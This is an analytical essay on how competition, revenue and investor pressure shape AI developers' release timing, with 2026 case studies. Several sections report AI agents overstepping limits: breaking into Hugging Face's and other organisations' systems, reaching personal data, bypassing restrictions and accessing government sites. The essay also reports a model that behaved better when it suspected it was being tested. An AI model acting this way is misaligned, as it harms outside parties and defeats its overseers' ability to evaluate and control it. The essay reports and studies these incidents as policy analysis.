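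Companies keep their leads longer than these figures suggest. Epoch counts any increase in the top score as a change in the lead, even if the increase is within the margin of error or the new model comes from the same developer. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days in late 2024, and OpenAI's o1 then led for another 98. The company was ahead for more than six months without a break.

A month makes little difference on this scale. Epoch AI calculates that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a developer that falls a month behind trails by about 1.2 points. The margin of error for GPT-5.5 Pro alone spans almost 12 points. Few customers would notice a 1.2-point difference in capability, although they might notice a lower price or a new feature.

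Developers also compete with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found that the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The lag is longer in cybersecurity, at six to seven months according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* argues that the gap is almost twice what public benchmarks show. But customers don't always need the best model. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judges that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

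Prices fall quickly too. Anthropic says that Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from October 2026, costs about 75 percent less to run than Haiku 4.5, which came out a year earlier, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. If the price of a given capability fell steadily at this rate, a developer that held back a finished model for a month would have to sell it for about 11 percent less. Haiku is only one product line, and prices for the most capable models may fall more slowly. Still, Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* concludes that a company would find it hard to keep a market advantage without continuing to improve its models or services.

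A short lead gives a developer a reason to hurry, but it also limits how much the developer can lose by waiting. Suppose that having the best model brings in an extra $0.5 billion a month until a rival releases a better one. If the rival will do so in seven weeks, the lead is worth about $0.8 billion, which is the most the developer can lose by delaying. If the rival needs a year, the lead is worth $6 billion. A month's delay costs $0.5 billion in both cases, but that is more than half the value of the shorter lead and only a twelfth of the value of the longer one.

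This reasoning assumes that customers always move to the best model. If they stay with whichever company they try first, a lead of seven weeks could bring in sales for years. (In Gan's model, this would mean a high κ.)

### Which customers stay

ChatGPT's users seem to stay. In November 2026 OpenAI told investors that about 100 million people paid for ChatGPT, or 8.5 percent of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). That implies nearly 1.2 billion weekly users, four years after the launch and after many changes at the top of Epoch's index. Most of them probably don't follow which model is best. But a user total doesn't show how many people also use a competitor's chatbot. It also overstates the users' value to OpenAI, because over 90 percent of them pay nothing.

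Business customers are worth more, and their spending has moved faster. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion, based on accounts published in the press. Anthropic's revenue that year was $4.6 billion, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports, and then more than twice as much in a single quarter of 2026. The table also uses third-quarter figures from The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. OpenAI's second-quarter revenue is calculated from its growth rate.

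| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | $13.1 billion | $4.6 billion |
| April to June 2026 | about $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion |
| July to September 2026 | $10 billion | $17 billion |

The two columns aren't fully comparable, because Anthropic counts all sales of its models through cloud companies as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales, as the Russian article *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) explains. Even so, Anthropic's revenue went from about a third of OpenAI's to well above it, helped by the popularity of Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic's quarterly growth then slowed from 144 to 47 percent, while OpenAI recovered with new models and lower prices.

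Perhaps few customers left either company, even though this looks like customers switching to the better product. Anthropic's prospectus gives a net revenue retention rate of about 900 percent, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. This means that customers who together spent $100 a year earlier now spend about $900, even counting those who spent less or stopped. Both companies also grew by about half in the third quarter. They seem to compete mainly for new spending, which is most of the money in such a fast-growing market.

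A developer that releases late could therefore lose a lot of new business without losing many existing customers. Many of Anthropic's customers, for example, pay by the token, so they can send next month's work elsewhere without cancelling anything. OpenAI's recovery suggests that a developer can win business back after falling behind for a few months, at least if it is already large and well known.

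### An estimate from published revenue

Anthropic's accounts allow a rough estimate of the sales lost to a month's delay. Revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter is about $5.65 billion a month, and quarterly growth of 47 percent is equivalent to 13.7 percent a month. If all of this growth comes from better models, and delaying the next model by a month stops growth for that month, Anthropic loses 13.7 percent of $5.65 billion, or about $0.77 billion in sales. It also saves the cost of serving those sales. Computing and infrastructure cost 55 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, so at the same rate the lost profit is about $0.35 billion.

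Anthropic loses nothing more if customers make up for the missed purchases as soon as the model appears. If it instead stays a month behind for a year, and its revenue is $0.77 billion lower each month, it loses about $9.2 billion in revenue and $4 billion in profit.

The first assumption makes these estimates too high, because some growth comes from extra computing capacity and from customers who find new uses for models they already have. The assumption about costs probably makes them too low, because the 55 percent includes the cost of training models, which Anthropic wouldn't save by selling less.

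OpenAI's results in the autumn of 2026 offer a crude comparison. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that revenue stayed at that annual rate from the end of September to the end of November, and that quarterly performance was nearly 20 percent below plan. If "performance" means revenue, the shortfall was about $1 billion a month. OpenAI had scrapped one Astra release before it introduced another in November, so delay may explain part of the shortfall, but the plan may also have been too optimistic. EconoTimes doesn't name a source for its figures. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI's annual rate was close to $70 billion, so one of the figures may be wrong.

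Even the higher estimate for Anthropic is small compared with the company's value, which was about $2 trillion after its first day of trading in November 2026. If a failure would destroy all of that value, a month of testing that cut the probability of failure by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $4 billion to the owners. With the lower estimate, a cut of 0.02 points would cover the cost of the delay. In the earlier example based on Gan's model, a month's delay had to remove 2.75 points of hazard to be worthwhile, mostly because the developer feared losing the prize.

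Lost sales are therefore too small to create the pressure Gan describes. Losing market position could cost much more. If a month's delay cut Anthropic's chance of keeping a position worth $1 trillion by one percentage point, the expected loss would be $10 billion. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much a month's delay would change that chance, and OpenAI's recovery suggests the effect might be small.

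### Chip contracts and investors

Delay can become more expensive even when a developer's models are no more useful than before. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to $518 billion of computing that it largely can't cancel. The Indian Express cites a New York Times tally of up to $807 billion, which includes agreements that depend on conditions such as how much capacity suppliers deliver. Developers have to book much of this capacity years in advance, before they know how much their customers will use.

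A developer owes the same fixed bill whether it releases a model this month or next, so the bill alone isn't a reason to hurry. But a delay costs more if the developer has already paid for its chips, because it then saves little by serving fewer customers. In the estimate above, Anthropic would lose close to the full $0.77 billion rather than $0.35 billion, unless it could use the idle chips for research. A company with a large fixed bill will also need new money sooner if sales disappoint.

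OpenAI has less room for delay than Anthropic. Its operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion, or about $3.6 billion a month, while Anthropic's was $567 million for the whole quarter. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI planned to raise no more than $20 billion more, which would cover five or six months of losses at that rate. It would last longer if part of the loss is an accounting charge rather than cash. OpenAI therefore has to keep persuading investors, and new models help it do so. Reporter.gr, a Greek news site drawing on Reuters, notes that each new capability can help justify the next funding round, infrastructure investment or share offering.

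Changes in investors' opinions can alter a developer's value by far more than a month's sales. Before Anthropic's share offering, some current and prospective investors cut their valuation of the company from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). They did so after Anthropic disclosed some of its finances, while technology shares were falling generally. If news of a delay reduced a $2 trillion valuation by 1 percent, the owners would lose $20 billion, five times the higher estimate of lost profit.

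The timing of a share offering matters because the company sells many shares at once. Anthropic expected to receive about $79.4 billion from its offering, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. A share price 5 percent lower would have cost it about $4 billion. A company planning an offering therefore has a strong reason to avoid bad news, and investors might well see a delayed model that way.

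There is some evidence that Anthropic tried to please customers shortly before it published its prospectus. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic advertised that its new models' safeguards would intervene 85 percent less often in medical and biology questions. Around the same time, OpenAI, whose offering was further away, warned about interruptions from Astra's safeguards. The contrast is consistent with an approaching offering making a developer less cautious, but Anthropic may simply have made its safeguards more accurate.

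Raising the money can also reduce the pressure. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei said the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and that the offering had put it in a stronger position to do so. The proceeds raised the $131 billion it already had to about $210 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Files for IPO at up to $2 Trillion Valuation* puts its computing commitments at $45 billion to $66 billion a year, so this money would cover more than three years of them without any sales. The founders also control 50.1 percent of the votes, which makes it hard for impatient shareholders to overrule them.

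Anthropic can therefore afford to wait, but it may choose not to. Shareholders who dislike a delay can still sell, which makes it more expensive to raise money again or to pay employees in shares. The money may also speed up the race. DW's *Why Anthropic has the edge over OpenAI in IPO race* (2026) reported that both companies hoped to use the proceeds of their offerings to outpace each other.

### Does a research lead grow?

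These costs would be much larger if a small lead in AI research grew into a large one. The usual argument is that the developer with the best model can use it to build the next model faster, and then use that one to build the model after it even faster.

The faster AI improves, the larger the capability gap that a month's delay creates. If two developers follow the same path a month apart, the second developer's model is 1.2 points worse at the current rate of 14 index points a year. If AI then triples the speed of research at both companies, the gap grows to 3.5 points, and customers are more likely to notice it. The second developer is still only a month behind, because it gets each new AI research assistant a month after the leader does. The delay itself grows only if the leader has an advantage that its rival won't have a month later, such as more chips bought with the income from being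 first.

Anthropic appears to take this possibility seriously. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as saying that its core business plan is to use AI to improve AI, or "closing the loop", and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. IBTimes Australia reports that Anthropic's published timeline places recursive self-improvement in early 2027. However, Anthropic has an interest in investors believing these expectations.

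Benchmark results so far give little support to the idea that leads are already growing. With growing leads, we would expect the same developer to stay ahead for longer and others to fall further behind. Epoch's data show frequent changes at the top and a steady rise of 14 points a year, with no acceleration since late 2024. The average lag of open-weight models grew slightly, from about three months in Epoch's October 2025 estimate to four in May 2026. But that summer the Chinese open model Kimi K3 reached frontier-level performance, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026).

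Rivals can also learn from a leader's models. An NDTV article on the pace of model releases describes distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. American companies have accused Chinese developers of distilling American models. Releasing a model makes distillation easier, so a developer that wants to protect a research lead may have a reason to release later.

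The index can't show whether a research lead grows, because it mostly measures released models, and a developer might be further ahead with a model it uses only internally. The steady rise in the index is also weak evidence about the speed of research, since an extra point may take more work at a higher score. Even if a research lead does grow, that is mainly a reason against slowing research rather than against delaying a release, since a developer can keep using its model internally during the delay.

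### Usefulness, rivals and money

The estimates for Anthropic give a rough idea of how much of the pressure comes from usefulness itself. If Anthropic had no rivals and didn't need to impress investors, a month's delay would cost it the profit on a month of extra sales, about $0.35 billion. If rivals take advantage of the delay and Anthropic stays behind for a year, the cost is about $4 billion, and the profit lost in the first month is less than a tenth of that. If the delay also lowers the company's valuation by 1 percent, the first month's lost profit is less than 2 percent of the owners' total loss.

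In July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta also wrote in a signed statement that no developer could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). They blamed competition rather than the income developers would give up by waiting.

Usefulness still matters because it determines how much there is to compete for. Investors wouldn't value Anthropic at $2 trillion, or lend money for data centres, if they expected few people to need its models. But most of the pressure to deploy quickly that comes from a gain in usefulness is indirect, and comes from the business that rivals might take and from investors' expectations. The pressure also depends on the developer's finances. A month without new revenue is a much bigger problem for OpenAI, which loses $3.6 billion a month,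 than for Anthropic, which came close to breaking even in the third quarter and has since raised nearly $80 billion.

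## What developers did as their models became more capable

Until the end of 2025, OpenAI generally left less and less time between finishing a model and selling it, as would be expected if greater usefulness only added to the pressure to deploy. In 2026, however, Anthropic kept its strongest model off general sale for four months and OpenAI abandoned a planned release, even though both companies were earning more than ever and had rivals close behind them.

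### From months of testing to days

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. According to the model's system card, the company spent those seven months testing the model, inviting outside experts to attack it and improving its safeguards. Some people were already using an early version of GPT-4 before the release through Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened users in February 2023.

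Anthropic also held back a model in this period. It wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research rather than release it. It began offering Claude to business customers in March 2023, once the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. By then, ChatGPT had already set the pace of deployment, as an earlier release of Claude would have done. Waiting was probably also easier in 2022 than it has been since, because nobody was selling a comparable chatbot or knew how many people would want one.

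In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its newest models, when they had once had months. Some testers of o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, had less than a week. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of that model's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI said it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them.

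That reply may well be partly true. Many of the tests for GPT-4 were new, while a team testing o3 could rerun existing ones, so the number of days is a crude measure of how thorough the work was. But automated tests find only the kinds of fault that somebody has already thought of, which probably excludes an ability that takes experts two months to discover.

Reports of how long a single model was tested can also differ by months, depending on which tests they describe. OpenAI reported in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that more than 100 outside testers had access to GPT-4o for several months before its launch in May 2024. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of the model for catastrophic risks into a single week. Both accounts could be right, because the outside testers worked with a series of unfinished versions, so there may have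 been very little time to test the final model. The widely copied claim that testing times have shrunk by 40 to 60 percent has no known primary source, so it doesn't settle the matter.

Some safety reports also came late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model's safety documentation about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. A late report doesn't prove that the tests were late, but it does mean that outsiders couldn't object until after the release.

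GPT-5.2 is the best example of a developer changing a release date because of a rival. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and many people considered it the leading model. OpenAI declared a "code red" and released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, about three weeks after Google's launch. Press reports said OpenAI had planned to release it in late December. Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business, told Wired that the company had been working on the model for months, but agreed that the extra resources had helped. The new model was better at spreadsheets, presentations and long projects, so the companies were competing on usefulness. The competition brought the release forward by only a week or two, and outsiders don't know whether OpenAI saved that time on safety tests or on finishing touches.

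### The four-month wait for Claude Mythos

Anthropic's longest delay of 2026 involved its "Mythos-class" models, which had unusually strong hacking abilities. According to Amodei's account, reported in *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic first had the models in February but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger protections against their use in cyberattacks. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. Amodei wrote that the company had probably sacrificed "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

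Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. About 50 partners used it to find more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, according to the blog post *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026). The post also reports Anthropic's statement that no company, including Anthropic itself, had safeguards strong enough for a wide release.

At the start of June, Anthropic was filing for its share offering and still hadn't released Mythos widely, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* reported. It released the general version, Claude Fable 5, within weeks. It is hard to tell from outside whether Anthropic had finished those safeguards by then or was unwilling to wait any longer, possibly because of investors' expectations.

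Despite the restriction, an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. By October, Anthropic said that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Defenders therefore had about six months from April before another developer offered a similar ability. That is enough time to repair a lot of software, but the advantage would have ended even if Anthropic had never released Mythos.

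The model worked well, and the danger was that buyers would use it against other people, so customers' demand for reliability doesn't explain this delay. Studies of fines and pollution suggest that markets do little to punish companies for harming outsiders, which would mean Anthropic was more careful than its customers required. It may have feared lawsuits or new regulation, or its managers may have cared about the harm. As in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, a large lead also made it easier to be cautious, and a lead of several months was unusual by the standards of Epoch AI's index.

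Anthropic still grew during the wait. Its revenue more than doubled from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, though its best model was on general sale for at most the last month of that period. Anthropic might have grown even faster with Mythos on sale, but as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a strong existing business can make the next advance less urgent.

Individual customers are worth more to a developer than what they pay. Anthropic calls them a "powerful top-of-funnel engine" in its prospectus, as quoted by The New Republic, because people who like Claude recommend it at work. A developer that keeps a model from the public loses some of those recommendations. In this case the loss was probably small, because people could still try the older Claude models.

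### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a security test. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) describes similar incidents at Anthropic, in which four models reached outside computer systems during safety evaluations because a testing partner had mistakenly left the models connected to the internet. The sessions lasted between 10 and 34 hours. In one session, an early version of a model gained administrator access to another organisation's system and reached someone's personal data while trying to complete an impossible task. Anthropic found no evidence that its models had deliberately tried to escape human oversight.

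All of this happened during testing, so holding back a general release would not have prevented it, and a longer period of the same testing would have created more opportunities for it. The two companies instead briefly paused work on new systems.

On 7 August, while preparing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the highest level of cybersecurity risk in its safety framework. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 1 September it confirmed the Critical rating. Two days later it began giving selected organisations access and said that paying ChatGPT users would follow within days. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, while a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities.

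OpenAI went from its first warning about Astra to the start of its release in 27 days, while Anthropic took four months with Mythos. OpenAI may have needed less time because it already had better safeguards. Anthropic had also been selling a Mythos-class model since June, so a delay by OpenAI in September would have lost it more business and done less to keep dangerous abilities out of circulation than Anthropic's earlier delay. Waiting can give everyone more time mostly when the company that waits is the first to reach a new ability.

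OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour.

Persistence is a large part of what makes an agent useful, because people who hand over a long task don't want the agent to give up at the first obstacle. But some obstacles are restrictions that a person put there on purpose, and an agent that works around those as determinedly as it works around a missing file is a liability. GPT-6.1's greater persistence, which customers pay for, seems to have come with a greater tendency to bypass restrictions, which made the model unsafe to sell.

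This case is the strongest support in the release record for the view that usefulness makes developers careful. Businesses don't want an agent that exceeds its permissions, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to fix the fault. It also had a political reason. The previous week it had disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation, and it had paused the training of its most advanced models. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. Releasing a model with a known weakness of the same type would have been very hard to defend.

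OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, a replacement for GPT-6.1, on 17 November, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), a Brazilian article that draws on Axios. That was 50 days after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1. The day after the release, the company wrote that it now demands more evidence of good behaviour throughout training and uses safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It said these requirements slow its releases but didn't estimate by how much.

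### The releases of 22 September

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower gains in capability in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), and OpenAI's Altman joined him. Ten days later, their companies released new models within hours of each other (The Straits Times, *Anthropic, OpenAI release cheaper AI even as safety fears grow*). Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 first. OpenAI followed with GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which it claimed handled tasks substantially better than Anthropic's top models. OpenAI could not have developed its models in those few hours, but it could have chosen when to announce them.

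The companies advertised these models mainly as cheaper. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 matched Fable on most tasks for 20 percent less, and Sol and Luna are faster, less expensive versions of Astra. A developer that promises to slow gains in capability can release models like these without breaking that promise. But a lower price makes a model more useful even if it can do nothing new, and the extra sales can pay for the next increase in capability. A promise to slow capability gains therefore doesn't limit much of the commercial competition between developers.

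Anthropic had some reason to delay releasing Opus 5.5. In Anthropic's own tests, it was the best-behaved model the company had evaluated, but it often suspected that it was being tested, which Anthropic acknowledged made its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Carlsmith argued that developers would find it hardest to hold back a model with good test results. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the same safeguards as Fable, which send risky requests to an older and weaker model. These safeguards protect against dangerous users, but they aren't designed for a model that behaves differently when it thinks it isn't being observed.

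Both companies were under pressure to earn a return on huge investments and were losing some business to cheap Chinese models. Anthropic was also weeks away from selling shares. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic earlier that month, said neither company was acting responsibly after the July break-in.

### How a threshold leaves room for judgement

Anthropic released its next major model, sold as Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* examines how Anthropic decided that the model was safe to release.

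In one test, teams of specialists worked on biological problems with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports written with Opus 5.5. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model remained below its second threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz agrees, but wants to know what result would have changed the company's conclusion. He describes its risk judgements as ultimately "a function of vibes", though he thinks most turn out well.

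Mowshowitz disagrees with Anthropic about whether its models have begun to speed up AI research enough to cross another threshold. A few days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was making research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly three times. After that report, he doesn't see how Anthropic could be confident that the threshold was still some way off.

Competition could influence a deployment decision without shortening any tests. If a company runs every planned evaluation and the results are ambiguous, it has to interpret them knowing what it could lose by delaying. Measuring how long testing took would not reveal this kind of haste. A company can also respond to ambiguous results with more caution, as Anthropic did when it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4.

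### Anthropic's delays in the autumn

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns patterns from a very large amount of data. The company wanted to better protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that six weeks is "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

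Anthropic also stopped the general release of some new frontier models. It first wants to improve its systems for detecting and preventing misuse, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. The company is moving well over 100 people into security, alignment and monitoring, and says it will extend the training delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei called the delays costly.

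Tech Trenches, which is sceptical, points out that Anthropic's own statements are the only source for both the original November date and the day training starts. It still believes there was some delay, because Anthropic had already mentioned one of more than a month in its October prospectus, where a false statement could have legal consequences.

A six-week delay is also short compared with how much Anthropic has sped up. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Smaller experiments continue during the delay, but even if all progress stopped for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year at double speed would bring as much progress as 92 weeks at the old pace. METR gives a wide range, from 1.3 to 3 times,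 and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. Even at 1.3 times, the 46 weeks would bring as much progress as about 60 at the old pace.

Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that new models could arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate and protect them, CBS News reports. If that happened, a fixed testing period would cover a larger jump in ability with each model, so a developer would have to test for longer to remain as careful as before.

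The companies' own staff have stronger models than their customers. According to Mowshowitz, METR's estimate of faster research concerned an internal Anthropic model more capable than Mythos 5.2. Axios interviewed more than two dozen people with knowledge of discussions at the two companies. According to Exame's account of those interviews, they described unreleased models that surpass anything on the market in mathematics, science and AI research but are harder to control. Some of these models may never be released to the public. The companies have discussed keeping future models internal or stopping the training of more advanced versions, but neither has announced such a policy for the whole next generation.

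A model can benefit its developer before it goes on sale. Exame reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, with help from a research version of Claude, and that specialists in computer-checked proofs said they had verified it. Such a result could greatly improve Anthropic's reputation, and the company didn't have to sell the model to get it. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a system inside the company doesn't remove the risks.

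### Why some waits were longer than others

The table compares the main cases. "Ready" is the date when training ended or when the developer is known to have had the model, though the model may not have been ready for sale by then.

| Model | Ready or under evaluation | Restricted release | General release | Stated reason for the timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Claude | Spring 2022 | March 2023, to business customers | July 2023, as Claude 2 | Anthropic didn't want to speed up the field |
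| GPT-4 | August 2022 | February 2023, through Bing | March 2023 | Testing and safeguards |
| o3 | Early 2025 | Testers only | April 2025 | OpenAI said its tests had become more efficient |
| GPT-5.2 | Not disclosed | None known | December 2025 | OpenAI denied that it was only reacting to Google |
| Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5 | February 2026 | April 2026 | June 2026 | Protection against use in cyberattacks |
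| GPT-6 Astra | August 2026 | 3 September 2026 | September 2026 | Training pause and extra safety work |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not disclosed | None known | 22 September 2026 | No delay announced |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | September 2026 | None | None | "Didn't quite meet the bar" |
| Newer Anthropic models | By November 2026 | None announced | On hold | Better detection of misuse |

Usefulness alone predicts these release dates poorly, because the more useful models of 2026 did not have the shortest waits. Mythos was a far more valuable product than GPT-4, yet Anthropic kept it off general sale for four months, while o3 reached the public after a much shorter period of testing.

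A developer's lead over its nearest rival better explains how long it took to release a model. OpenAI and Anthropic took most of a year to release GPT-4 and the first Claude, when nobody else was selling anything similar, and Anthropic took four months to release Mythos when it was well ahead. OpenAI rushed GPT-5.2 out just after Google had overtaken it. The wait for Astra, which came out after Fable, was a matter of weeks. This pattern fits a weaker version of the view, defended by Hendrycks and his co-authors, that competition makes developers hasty, because a developer with a lead did choose to use part of it for safety.

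GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't fit this pattern, because OpenAI had no comfortable lead in late September. Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 six days earlier. But OpenAI could demonstrate a specific fault, of a type that had just embarrassed it in public. In terms of the first section's inequality, it could expect another month or two of work to remove a large part of the risk, and the loss from another failure had become much easier to imagine. Opus 5.5 raised a vaguer concern, that good results might not carry over to real use, and nobody knew how much a month's delay would reduce it.

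These cases give little support to the third view, that early release is safer. OpenAI found the fault in GPT-6.1 before the model had any customers, and Anthropic's 50 partners found thousands of vulnerabilities without a general release. Outside use was valuable in the Mythos case, but Anthropic had chosen the users.

These conclusions rest on nine cases from two companies, and the evidence is uneven. Companies announce their own restraint, while outsiders usually learn about haste from employees who talk to reporters. Some releases were probably rushed without outsiders ever finding out, and some models were probably abandoned quietly because they weren't good enough to sell.

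### Chips, theft, lawsuits and publicity

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that it sometimes accepts short-term losses to do the right thing. He adds that at other times it doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways that aren't obvious. A delay can have several causes, and the developer has an incentive to cite the most flattering one.

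A shortage of chips could have contributed to the Mythos delay. Serving 50 partners takes much less computing than serving everyone willing to pay, and Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need even more computing than it has already booked. A shortage would also have reduced the revenue lost by waiting. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company already sells all its computing at $10 an hour and that customers would pay $12 an hour to use a new model. Releasing the model would raise revenue by at most 20 percent, however many people wanted it, because each new sale would displace an old one. This may partly explain how Anthropic could grow so fast without releasing its best model widely.

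But a chip shortage can't explain how Anthropic now decides who can buy its models. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 differ only in their safeguards, so they should cost about the same to run, yet only approved organisations can buy Mythos. Anthropic restricts access to it because of danger, not cost. It may have restricted access for the same reason between February and June, with a chip shortage making the decision easier.

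Cost could also partly explain the order in which developers release models. If a developer's largest model is too expensive for most customers, the developer loses few sales by limiting access until it has a cheaper version. The September releases show how much companies gain from lower prices. This explanation fits GPT-6.1 Astra less well, because OpenAI was already selling the previous Astra and replaced the version it shelved with another one.

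The pretraining delay is weaker evidence of concern for outsiders than the restriction of Mythos was, because much of its purpose was to prevent theft. Anthropic told investors that it wanted to protect its weights and other intellectual property. Stolen weights could help criminals or a hostile government, but they would also give a competitor the company's most valuable asset, so Anthropic's owners would gain from better security even if they cared about nobody else. The delay also leaves Anthropic with chips to serve customers until January, so the company recovers some of the cost.

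Legal risk and safety overlap more than they compete, since a developer whose agents enter other people's computers may face lawsuits or prosecution. If OpenAI kept GPT-6.1 off the market because it feared legal action, it still delayed the release. But its caution would then depend on courts and officials continuing to pay attention, and might not extend to dangers that the law doesn't cover.

The least charitable explanation for Anthropic's warnings is publicity. Tech Trenches observes that in 2026 they repeatedly coincided with a product launch or a financing event, though it admits it can't prove anyone planned this. The training delay appeared first as a risk in the prospectus and then, 11 days after the shares began trading, as an example of responsible leadership. But with so many launches and financial announcements in one year, some were bound to fall close to a warning.

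Investors at least didn't seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of Amodei's announcement, according to WPXI. The previous section's estimates attributed most of the cost of a delay to a possible drop in the company's valuation, but this rise isn't a good test of whether they were too pessimistic. The prospectus had disclosed the training delay before the shares were on sale, so anyone who bought them could already have known about it. Index funds also had to buy the shares by that day's close because a major index was adding the company, according to Tech Trenches.

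## Can one developer hold back alone?

Anthropic's decision to delay its models in 2026 was voluntary, because it had already withdrawn its promise to pause. Under earlier versions of its safety framework, the responsible scaling policy, the company had committed to stop developing more powerful models if it didn't have adequate safeguards for them. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this commitment and relies instead on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

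Anthropic's main argument was that if one careful developer stops while the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. This is a good reason not to promise an indefinite halt, but a weaker reason to reject a delay of a month or two, because after a delay that short a developer is still close enough to the front to keep doing that research.

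The new condition may rarely hold. By Epoch AI's count, the median model led for about seven weeks, and Anthropic decides what counts as a significant lead. A company can still be careful after dropping a promise. Anthropic held back its Mythos-class models in the months that followed without any pledge to do so. But rivals can't count on caution that a company hasn't promised, which matters if they would be careful in return.

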